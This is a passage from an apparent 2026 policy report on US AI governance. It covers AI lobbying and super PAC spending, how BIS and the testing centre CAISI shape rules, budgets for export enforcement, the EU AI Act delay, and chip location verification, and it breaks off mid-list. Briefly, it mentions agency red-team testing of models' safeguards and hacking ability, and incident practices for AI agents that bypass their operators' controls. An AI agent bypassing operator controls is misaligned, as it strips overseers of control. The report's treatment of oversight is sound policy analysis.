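| Company | July to September 2025 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $1.9 million | $2.15 million |
| Anthropic | $1.0 million | $2.11 million |
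| OpenAI | $0.92 million | $1.53 million |

Nvidia uses a different accounting method from the other two, so the rows aren't exactly comparable. The older technology companies still spend far more. Meta alone reported $6.5 million in the last quarter of 2025, according to Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026).

The reports list the bills a company lobbied on but not which side it took. Anthropic listed the AI Overwatch Act and a children's online safety bill. OpenAI's subjects included security tests for its most advanced models and antitrust protection for competitors that share information. Some of this lobbying may support rules. According to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the Financial Times that the companies want both to deter regulation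 and to win government support for their industry.

Not all of the election spending is on the side of no regulation, although Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, says that all the money is.

### Two networks funded by AI wealth

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs founded in August 2025, wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its main donors are the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna. Public First wants stricter rules. Its founders are two former members of Congress, Republican Chris Stewart and Democrat Brad Carson, who also leads Americans for Responsible Innovation.

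Public First also depends on AI money. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Public First Action, the network's nonprofit arm, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. The company stipulated that its gift could not pay for election work, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), but a gift that covers a network's other costs leaves more of its other donations for elections.

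Each side's donors have a business interest as well as a view about risk. Investors in AI companies would bear part of the cost of new duties. Anthropic already has its own safety policies, so rules requiring similar ones would probably cost it less than they would cost its competitors. Both sides can still be sincere, and many of Public First's donors do fear a catastrophe, but a congressional office hearing from a safety group may reasonably ask who funds the group.

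The safety groups have also used the tactics they criticize. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against Lori Trahan over the June draft without mentioning its safety provisions. One ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children, according to Leicht. He expects much more money to arrive when AI companies go public and their employees become rich. He wants donors to spread it among many organizations with different politics, since a single cluster of safety groups gives opponents an easy target.

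### New York's 12th District

The networks' largest fight was a Democratic primary in New York City in June 2026. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's safety law for advanced AI. Leading the Future began attacking him in November 2025, when he "wasn't even close to frontrunner status" (Weigel 2025, *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*). He welcomed the publicity the attack brought him.

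Leicht puts the spending at $19 million, while Sledge counted $21.3 million from the two networks in federal records. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that more than $8.1 million was spent against Bores and about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

Leading the Future could claim to have defeated Bores, its chosen target. But Lasher had been the presumptive nominee from the start, so Bores might have lost without any outside spending. Public First's money may also have helped Bores even though he lost, since he started far behind and finished second. Nobody can separate these effects because both sides spent large sums and there was only one election.

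The fight did affect the donors. Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected. The investor Ron Conway, Leading the Future's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Both networks then mostly stayed out of competitive autumn races. Sledge calculated that only 5 percent of their direct spending went to contested general elections.

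### The November results

By NDTV Profit's count, Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and 41 of its 48 candidates won, with two races still uncalled. Public First spent more than $63 million and 10 of its 17 won. Leading the Future's record looks better mainly because the network backed many candidates in safe seats. A linked super PAC took a risk by spending $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina whose Democratic opponent had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". She lost, although Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024.

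The winning candidates backed by Public First include Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who wrote state AI laws. Democrats won widely that night, so these two victories are weak evidence that the money worked. Valerie Foushee's primary in North Carolina could be stronger evidence, because a Public First group spent more than $1.6 million on her and NDTV Profit describes her win as narrow. But Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler write in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that she "sailed" to victory.

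Public opinion probably limited what the industry's money could do. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Voters also rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Stan. Fairshake had not faced such opposition, because few voters had strong feelings about cryptocurrency. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, thinks members of Congress now fear voters on this issue more than they fear the AI industry's spending.

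The winners did not always adopt their backers' views, either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then came out for state AI rules that its donors oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the network's main beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails. Leicht thinks the money also leads candidates to avoid talking about AI at all, because any position might bring millions of dollars of advertising into the race. If he is right, spending by both networks has made it harder to find sponsors for AI bills, including those Public First wants.

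Leading the Future may still influence AI legislation through its spending. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, responded to the election results by pointing out that AI regulation can't pass without 60 votes in the Senate, and the members the network helped elect could withhold some of those votes. The first real test of that influence will come when the new Congress votes on an AI bill.

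## How do an agency's habits and authority shape a rule?

If the new Congress passes an AI bill, an agency will have to write the rules under it, and the choice of agency will affect what those rules require. In *Bureaucracy* (1989), James Q. Wilson, who devised the scheme of winners and losers described earlier, used "culture" to mean the lasting way an agency's staff think about their central tasks. He argued that staff put less energy into duties that don't fit this idea of the job, and that their leaders may refuse such duties altogether. J. Edgar Hoover, for example, kept the FBI out of drug investigations for decades, partly because he feared they would corrupt his agents.

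An agency's legal authority determines what it can compel, and its culture affects how staff use the discretion the law leaves them. BIS and NIST, both part of the US Commerce Department, differ in authority and culture. If a proposal gives a task to "the Commerce Department", either agency could end up with it.

### Export licensing at BIS

BIS has to both permit and restrict trade. Its official mission covers national security, foreign policy and economic goals, and includes promoting American leadership in technology, according to *Export Controls* (2025), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office. Licensing officers cost American firms sales if they refuse too many applications and may help a foreign army if they approve too many.

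The Departments of Defense, Energy and State can each recommend that BIS approve a licence application, deny it or return it without a decision. If they disagree, the case goes to an interagency committee, and BIS then records the outcome and issues any licence.

BIS also keeps the files and writes the final text, which gives it an advantage over the other three. It stores reports on foreign buyers' reliability on a classified site that few Defense and Energy staff can open. Energy officials told GAO that they don't always know when such a report exists. Some reviewers admitted that they had recommended denying a licence just to start a formal dispute, because everyone involved then receives more information.

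Defense officials also said that, on seven licences, BIS had removed conditions the committee had agreed to. They found the licences while looking up precedents for new applications. BIS replied that it had removed conditions from only five of the seven, and that these conditions either repeated promises the exporter had already made or didn't apply to the sale.

The same disagreement could easily arise if BIS made location verification a condition of a chip licence. A licensing officer might think the check duplicates the exporter's promise that the chips will stay in the licensed country, while an engineer would want it because the promise might be false. GAO recommended that BIS consult the other departments before changing their conditions, and Commerce agreed.

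BIS can also bypass this review. In June 2026 it restricted Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models through an "is informed" letter, by which the agency can tell one company that it needs a licence without issuing a general rule. Anthropic needed a licence before giving access to any foreign national, including its own employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

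Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* reports that the letter relied on a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. That section normally requires BIS to work with Defense, Energy and State to identify such technologies, and to invite public comment. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the Anthropic decision had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reported. Commerce withdrew the requirement after 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

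BIS's habits probably explain little about this episode. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the decision to a contest for influence among people close to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and former AI adviser David Sacks. The agency's habits are a better guide to the thousands of routine licences that never reach such people.

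### Voluntary testing at NIST

NIST develops measurements and technical standards, and companies mostly adopt them by choice. CAISI works the same way. The Biden administration created it as the AI Safety Institute, and early agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic gave it access to their major new models before and after release.

By March 2026 CAISI had agreements with three frontier developers, according to a NIST presentation (2026). The agreements let its staff try to break a model's safeguards, which a company's terms of service would otherwise forbid. In return, staff shared the results confidentially. A regulator could demand this access, but CAISI needs companies to keep agreeing to it, so its staff have good reason to be useful and discreet.

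The agency's name lost the word "safety" in 2025, and none of the focus areas in the March presentation mentions it. They range from spreading AI through the economy to protecting American AI from adversaries. Yet two people familiar with the work told Transformer that the testing of frontier models continued much as before. Wilson's theory would predict this, because a new name does little to change what staff do each day.

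CAISI had also started bringing other agencies together, though no statute gave it this role. It chaired a task force on national security testing whose members included the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks.

### The June 2026 executive order

On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It put the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge of a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

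The three lead agencies must consult NIST, but the order doesn't name CAISI. NIST's role was a late addition. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a May draft omitted the Commerce Secretary from the officials to consult. The draft also gave the government 90 days of access, which some industry officials had wanted to cut to 14.

There was a reasonable case for giving the work to the NSA, because its staff have secret knowledge of how foreign governments attack computers and a published test result could show criminals which model to use. But the NSA's staff are used to keeping findings secret, while NIST's are used to publishing methods so that other people can check them. The transfer also narrowed the subject, since CAISI's national security tests covered chemical and biological dangers as well as hacking, and the order's classified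 process covers only hacking.

A week after the signing, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. The administration had stopped the center from publishing its assessments of AI models. The order didn't require this, so the timing only suggests a connection.

The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorize mandatory licensing. Ten days later, BIS required Anthropic to get a licence. The two actions don't conflict legally, because the clause limits only that section and the order doesn't affect agencies' existing statutory powers. But a researcher who had read only the order could have concluded that no federal agency would require a developer to get a licence for an AI model.

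### The dispute over publication

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected to the publication halt in a letter to the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. Budd (2026) accepted that the NSA's expertise was critical but asked the White House to let CAISI work alongside the agency and publish "to the extent possible". His argument was about competition with China and did not mention catastrophic risk. He wrote that CAISI's public evaluations had exposed security flaws in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which helped American businesses avoid them.

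Budd also wrote that the order let the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. A more natural reading of the text is that the director decides only which models are covered, and the three lead agencies decide together about sharing. If that reading is right, the Treasury or CISA could argue for more openness without challenging the NSA's authority.

Neither official seems to have answered the letter in public. Kratsios told a House hearing in July that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*), but that doesn't settle whether CAISI may publish. On August 3 the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary testing framework. It released neither the document nor the measures testers would use, Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary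 AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*.

CAISI's staff then lost a formal protection in August, when Commerce cut its scientific integrity policy's commitments against suppressing, delaying or altering findings, according to a letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2026). The change came a day after a disputed Census Bureau report and may have had nothing to do with AI, but the policy applies to all of Commerce's agencies, including NIST.

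Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, complained in October that the Commerce Department had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years (House Science Committee Democrats, *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests*, 2026).

By November the center had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". It had no permanent head. The White House had removed one director, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started in April, and his successor resigned within months. Two former officials said the administration had asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Critics worry that officials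 there could soften findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and money.

CAISSI still contributes to public work on AI. In October it joined the NSA and CISA in issuing ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents bypass their operators' controls, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale AI released a test of chemistry knowledge it had developed with the center, along with overall results for about 30 models. The halt therefore seems to apply mainly to the government's own judgments of particular models.

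White House officials have meanwhile taken over dealings with the developers. In October a new Super Intelligence Force began work on a 120-day deadline and told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). On December 3, members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies that had signed September's voluntary safety accord. The companies will aim to have board committees review their compliance by January 31, and they agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026), which lets them choose who checks their models.

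### What "an agency should" leaves out

If a paper recommended that "an agency should test frontier models for dangerous hacking ability before release", the recommendation could describe three quite different rules.

| Agency | What its staff mostly do | Power over an AI model | Likely form of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Develop tests and guidance | None without the developer's agreement | A voluntary test, with confidential results |
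| BIS | Decide on export licences | Can require a licence for foreign access | A licence requirement, possibly for one company |
| NSA | Gather intelligence and protect secrets | None under the June order | A voluntary test against a classified threshold |

A developer could refuse the first and last of these. A BIS licence would bind the developer, but BIS can control only exports and foreign access, so the rule would not directly cover an American who used the model to attack an American hospital. If the NSA ran the test, outside researchers could not check whether its threshold was sensible. An author who doesn't name an agency hasn't decided which of these weaknesses to accept.

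The paper should also identify which officials would lose influence if its proposal succeeded. CAISI had the relevant technical staff and chaired the interagency task force, but the Treasury and the NSA had more senior advocates when the White House assigned the work. Anyone who wants CAISI to regain the lead would need to offer those agencies something, perhaps a permanent role in cyber testing, while CAISI handled biology and published what it safely could.

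A testing body can have influence without regulatory power. Like CAISI, the UK's AI Security Institute cannot compel companies, but it works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. Transformer notes that OpenAI and Anthropic credited the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities in their 2026 models and credited CAISI with none. The comparison is imperfect because CAISI shared its results in confidence.

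Some members of Congress have discussed moving the center to the Energy, State or Defense departments, partly because Commerce's job of promoting growth could conflict with safety testing. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have taken the center out of NIST but kept it in Commerce, and would have had it license the auditors who inspect developers. Licensing would give the center's staff real authority, but companies might share less with a body that could later penalize their auditors.

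A proposal that names an agency can also go out of date quickly. A paper that described CAISI as the government's hub for model testing would have been right in March 2026 and misleading by June. Authors can reduce this problem by naming the legal power as well as the office that holds it. A statute lets BIS require export licences, and only Congress can repeal it. No statute gave CAISI its central role in federal testing, so a three-page order was enough to give the lead to other agencies.

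## Who pays for a new rule, and who enforces it?

An agency can have clear legal authority over a product and still lack the staff to exercise it. BIS can require a licence for an advanced chip, but then an officer has to read the application, and months later someone has to check whether the chip is where the exporter promised to keep it. Congress funds this work separately from granting the authority.

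### What BIS asked for and what Congress gave

BIS had a budget of $191 million in fiscal 2025. The Trump administration requested $303 million for fiscal 2026, and House appropriators included the full amount in their bill, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025). The Senate committee's bill provided $211 million, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version* (2025). Congress settled on $235 million, which gave BIS about two-fifths of the requested increase.

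The administration then asked for $450 million for fiscal 2027. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*, a law firm's analysis of the request, calls it the largest single-year increase in the agency's history.

| BIS budget | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Administration's request | $303 million | $450 million |
| House committee's bill | $303 million | $450 million |
| Senate committee's bill | $211 million | $414.2 million |
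| Law | $235 million | A stopgap, largely at 2026 levels |

The 2027 House figure comes from the House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill*, and the Senate figure from the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. Both committees now want far more for BIS than either chamber would have considered two years ago. But the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) did not release its text until November 12, six weeks into the fiscal year it was meant to fund.

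By November 30 none of the 12 annual spending bills had become law. The House had passed three and the Senate none, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*. The government was running on a stopgap funding bill that expired on December 11, and Senator Mike Rounds, who sits on the Senate Appropriations Committee, expected another one lasting "until sometime in February or March" (Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*).

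The White House wanted the next stopgap to last until March 31, with exceptions for programmes that needed more than last year's funding. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) mentions exceptions for NASA's moon programme, missile defence and submarines, but none for BIS. Without one, BIS would spend half the fiscal year at an annual rate $215 million below its request, and it couldn't begin the large round of hiring that the request was meant to fund. The incoming Democratic majorities could then change the figure again.

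### What the Chip Security Act would cost

The Chip Security Act would add to BIS's work. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's March 2026 version would have BIS require exporters to adopt safeguards for AI chips, which might include location trackers, on-site audits or legal attestations. According to the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates what bills would cost, BIS's extra tasks would be to finish the regulations, process licence applications, identify exporters who have no licence, and write reports to Congress.

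CBO's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that those tasks would require ten full-time employees. At an average of $240,000 a year each, they would cost $2.4 million a year, or $12 million from 2026 to 2031, with a partial first year. According to the estimate, this spending depends on appropriated funds. Congress may pass the Act as part of the annual defence bill, as its leaders planned in early December, but BIS's money would still have to come from the Commerce spending bill.

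The amount is about 1 percent of BIS's 2026 budget, so the agency could probably write the rule without new money if its leaders wanted to, but they would have to take ten people off other work. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told Congress in July that his enforcement officials already had more cases and leads than they could handle (Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*).

CBO's list of tasks doesn't include visiting a data centre abroad after a chip reports the wrong location, or deciding which of several hundred such reports to investigate first. Anyone who advocates location verification as a way to catch smugglers is relying on that work, and would need to say who does it.

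The estimate also omits what exporters would spend on the safeguards. Exporters of advanced chips already need a licence and have no right to one, so under federal budgeting law a new licence condition doesn't count as a mandate on business. CBO did consider the smaller burden on firms without a licence, which would have to supply information on request, and expected it to cost less than $214 million a year, the level at which a mandate gets closer scrutiny. A sponsor can therefore call the bill cheap for taxpayers even if a chipmaker has calculated that the engineering would be expensive.

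The Chip Security Act relies on things that other bills would pay for. CBO's *H.R. 4920, Bureau of Industry and Security Information Technology Modernization Act* (2026) estimates that modernising the bureau's computer systems would cost $99 million over the same six years, about eight times as much as the chip bill. GAO found that BIS keeps licence application information in several separate systems. If exported chips start reporting their locations, BIS will need somewhere to store the reports and a way to match each one to a licence. CBO expects almost none of the modernisation money to be spent in the first year, so a chip rule that took effect quickly would have to run on the old systems.

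Another bill would let BIS hire up to 25 technical experts outside the normal civil service process. CBO's *BIS Strategic Talent Recruitment to Enhance National Guardrails for Technological Handling Act* estimates that each expert would cost about $390,000 a year, including benefits and operating expenses, and the whole programme $45 million. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved all three bills in the spring of 2026. Together they would cost about $26 million a year, or 11 percent of the bureau's 2026 budget, but none of them provides the money.

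### Who would do the checking

BIS grew for a decade without a long-term plan for its staff. According to GAO, its funded positions rose from 403 in fiscal 2013 to 585 in 2024, while its funding roughly doubled. About 60 percent of the extra money came in 2022 and 2023. BIS used it mainly to enforce controls on Russia after the invasion of Ukraine and to set up an office for the security of communications technology. The bureau last planned its workforce as a whole in 2016 and has since worked out its needs one budget request at a time.

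GAO recommended a long-term plan. Commerce agreed, then told GAO in December 2025 that it didn't intend to respond further to the audit. GAO still lists all four recommendations as open, including the one about consulting other departments before changing licence conditions.

Those counts stop in 2024, and some of the funded positions may have been vacant. Several former Commerce officials have since told CBS News that up to 50 skilled employees left in 18 months, including experts in semiconductors and export enforcement, according to RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026). The number is uncertain because RedState is a partisan site, the officials were anonymous, and Commerce didn't respond to CBS. If most of them came from BIS, it would have lost staff equal to nearly a tenth of its 2024 positions, and people who understand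 both chips and smuggling are hard to replace.

RedState also relays a report in The Atlantic that the Commerce Department moved BIS agents to Secretary Howard Lutnick's personal security detail, usually three or four at a time. BIS has fewer than 200 agents. The department acknowledged the assignments, called them temporary and cited threats against the secretary. It said the number of agents had increased but gave no figures.

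Most of the 2027 request would go to enforcement. Kessler asked to increase the enforcement unit's budget from $122 million to $301 million and its staff from 299 positions to 669. The largest item is nearly $152 million for 290 agents and 23 support specialists, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS*. Kessler testified that the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger", though the request would a little more than double it.

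Lutnick told House appropriators that the new agents would pay for themselves through fines. Penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, but a few cases made up much of the total. Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement* puts the bureau's civil penalties for fiscal 2025 at $108 million, of which $95 million came from one company, the chip-design software seller Cadence Design Systems. Nobody can predict from these figures how much the 290th new agent would bring in. BIS also can't fund itself through fines, because the government can spend only a portion of these penalties without a further appropriation, according to CBO.

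#### Officers abroad

Exported chips usually have to be checked in another country. Kessler said BIS had 25 enforcement officials overseas and wanted 65. The Atlantic counted about a dozen agents, perhaps because some of the 25 posts were empty or the two figures cover different jobs.

In fiscal 2025 BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries, nearly all of them after the goods had shipped. Officers at embassies and consulates did about 88 percent of them. That is roughly 65 checks a year per officer if there were 25 officers, or about 135 if there were 12, across every kind of controlled product. CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Even at the low end of that range, these officers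 could inspect only a small fraction of the trade by hand.

This is a good argument for location verification. If chips reported their location, officers could learn which of a thousand warehouses to visit, and the same 25 people would catch more. But they would still have to make the visits, and a system that produced many false alarms could leave them worse off.

#### Licences

The request does much less for the licensing side of BIS. It includes $11.7 million for 38 engineers and technical experts, but Kessler described their job as supporting enforcement. According to the law firm's article, the request doesn't mention the existing backlog of licence applications. The article also cites reports that BIS placed internal holds on licences in 2025 and told licensing staff not to discuss cases informally with applicants. In *Mind the Gap*, Powers (2026) describes the same shift, with Commerce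 emphasizing enforcement and engaging less with industry.

More chip sales now need a licence. A rule that took effect on November 19 requires one for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, with some exceptions. It also requires one for chips going to data centres anywhere that provide a certain amount of computing power to Chinese companies (Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026)). If BIS makes location verification a condition of those licences, its officers will have to judge each exporter's verification method as well as each buyer.

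Delay also hurts a rule politically. An honest exporter who waits months for an answer has reason to oppose the next condition, whatever its merits, and may tell members of Congress that a rule meant to catch smugglers is stopping lawful sales.

#### Decisions that money doesn't buy

Some of BIS's enforcement failures had little to do with staff numbers. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organizations that face stricter licence requirements, and adding a company to it costs almost nothing compared with hiring agents. One former Commerce official told CBS News that additions had stopped, and another said that a year had passed without one for the first time in 18 years. The last addition was on October 9, 2025. The first official also said that BIS's enforcement officers had found suspicious activity at sites in Southeast Asia that had received Nvidia chips, and that Commerce directors did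 nothing about it.

The department's record penalties are a partial answer to the officials' account, which is only one side of the story. Still, the account fits the timing of the next listing. BIS listed the Singapore company Megaspeed on November 23, 2026, during the Nvidia scandal, although Commerce said its investigation began in 2024. Three days before the listing, the department's inspector general opened a review of how BIS oversees advanced chips.

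The officers in this account already had evidence, though tracking data would have made it stronger. A statute can reduce the problem by setting a deadline for acting on a report, or by requiring BIS to tell Congress how many reports it received and what it did about them. Either clause costs very little, but an understaffed agency may meet a deadline by closing cases quickly.

### A hundred million dollars for CAISI

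Testing AI models gets far less money than export control. Congress gave CAISI "up to $10 million" for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), and FedScoop reports that the center received the same amount in each of the two previous years. Its staff were asked to keep up with several generations of models on a flat budget. NIST's slides put current funding slightly higher, at $11 million, and list a request of $28 million for 2027 (Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*).

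Members of Congress have proposed much more. The Great American AI Act, the June discussion draft, included $100 million a year for the center from 2027 to 2029, plus fees. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office correctly described this money as "authorized", but Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) mistakenly said the draft would "appropriate" it. Even if the draft had become law word for word, appropriators could have kept giving the center $10 million.

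Even the authorization shrank in committee. The separate bill that the House Science Committee approved in June would authorize $20 million a year through 2032. Obernolte, its sponsor, called that "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher figure but didn't want it to endanger the bill. Obernolte also conceded that nobody yet knew how much the center needed.

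Researchers who have run model evaluations could help with that last question, because they know how many people and how much computing power a test takes. At CBO's estimate of $390,000 for each technical expert at BIS, $10 million would pay for roughly 25 people, $28 million for about 70 and $100 million for about 250, excluding computing time. The center's pay rules may differ, and the Science Committee's bill would cap the number of "critical technical experts" it could hire. Obernolte tried to remove that cap too and withdrew the amendment for the same reason. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the committee in July that people with these skills can easily earn more in private companies, so he hoped to recruit them for short tours of duty.

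ABC News puts the American center's budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, while Transformer reports that the British institute has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. By either estimate, the US spends far less than the UK on checking the leading AI models, although American companies build most of them.

The $28 million request is part of a budget in which the administration wants to cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. Because CAISI would gain $17 million, the rest of the laboratories would lose about $132 million. The House committee's bill would give the laboratories slightly less than the administration requested, and its summary doesn't mention CAISI.

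The same House bill nearly doubles BIS's budget. CBO counts BIS's export-control costs as national defence, and the bill sets a separate limit for defence spending, so BIS probably competes with fewer agencies for money than NIST does. Anyone choosing an agency for a new duty should weigh this advantage against BIS's narrower legal reach. Ted Budd's argument for CAISI, that its tests protect American businesses from flawed Chinese models, may also appeal to appropriators who already fund export controls on those grounds.

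### Europe's postponed duties

European lawmakers responded to a lack of capacity by postponing the AI Act's heaviest requirements, which apply to "high-risk" systems such as software that sorts job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Developers would have had to meet these rules on data quality, documentation and human oversight from August 2, 2026.

Companies' duties under the Act depended on standards bodies and national governments doing their part first. The European standards bodies missed their 2025 deadline for the technical standards, so companies couldn't be sure what compliance meant. Each member state also had until August 2025 to name the authorities that would police the Act. Many were late, and some countries would have had no one to check compliance.

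In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, and Parliament and the Council agreed to one. The amending law took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the duties would have begun. The duties now start on December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates.

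Missing standards were a real obstacle to putting the duties in force, but large European companies had been asking for a pause since July 2025, and the Commission was trying to cut the cost of regulation generally. A government that wanted the duties in force could have spent more on the standards work, or let authorities advise companies for a year before fining them. The delay was also easier to defend as a technical necessity than as a concession to industry.

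The Commission first wanted the duties to start once standards and other support were available, with the two later dates as a backstop. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates, which companies can plan around. But fixed dates carry the same risk as the original ones, that the standards bodies and national authorities won't be ready in time, and the new law gives neither a budget.

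## How would chip location verification work?

Location verification means any method of checking that an exported chip is in the country where its licence allows it to be. Its main purpose is to catch smugglers who evade US controls on selling advanced AI chips to China by importing the chips legally into another country, often in Southeast Asia, and then shipping them on.

Federal prosecutors described this route when they charged Greg Lui, who owns a computer company near Los Angeles. They allege that he sent more than $300 million of restricted hardware to China while claiming that the buyers were in Malaysia and Singapore, to which it could be exported without a licence (Los Angeles Times, *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China*, 2026). One purchase order covered 27 servers with Nvidia H100 chips, for about $7.6 million. A packing list gave Kuala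 Lumpur as their destination, but soon afterwards an alleged accomplice emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to China.

### How many chips reach China

The best current estimate is from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which is the source of the range of 290,000 to 1.6 million given earlier. Epoch is 90 percent confident in that range, and its middle estimate through 2025 is 660,000 "H100-equivalents". One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, a chip released in 2022, though news reports sometimes give these figures as numbers of chips. Many smuggled chips are newer and faster, so the middle estimate corresponds to about 466,000 physical chips. These would supply roughly a third of China's AI computing power.

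Epoch estimated this figure in two ways. Its researchers first added up the chips that had left legal supply chains according to indictments and journalists, about 280,000 H100-equivalents. They reduced that number to allow for false allegations, then scaled it up on the assumption that only about a quarter of smuggling is detected, which gave about 530,000. Separately, they multiplied the likely number of dealers in China by the likely sales of each, which gave about 700,000.

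The rough agreement is encouraging, but both calculations involve guesswork. Epoch chose its detection rate partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two cases also make up nearly nine-tenths of the alleged total. One is the indictment of people linked to the server maker Super Micro. The other involves the Singapore company Megaspeed, which imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, though Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 may be in China, but the shortfall doesn't prove it.

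Other evidence also suggests smuggling. Researchers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' stated stock implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS (2025) warns that the data are patchy and probably unreliable. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Customs offices often classify the same goods differently, so smuggling may not explain the whole gap.

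By contrast, C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, could trace only 50 diverted shipments, worth about $13.4 million, in trade records that named the chips. Trade records rarely name smuggled chips, which is a good reason to collect evidence from the chips themselves.

### Timing a reply

Most proposals rely on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. If a chip answers a message quickly, it must be near the sender. The 2024 study *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from a think tank called the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes how this could work, and most later work builds on it. The check has four steps.

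1. A trusted "landmark" server, whose location the verifier has confirmed, sends the chip a fresh random message, called a challenge, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the challenge with a secret key that its manufacturer stored in it, and sends the signed reply back.
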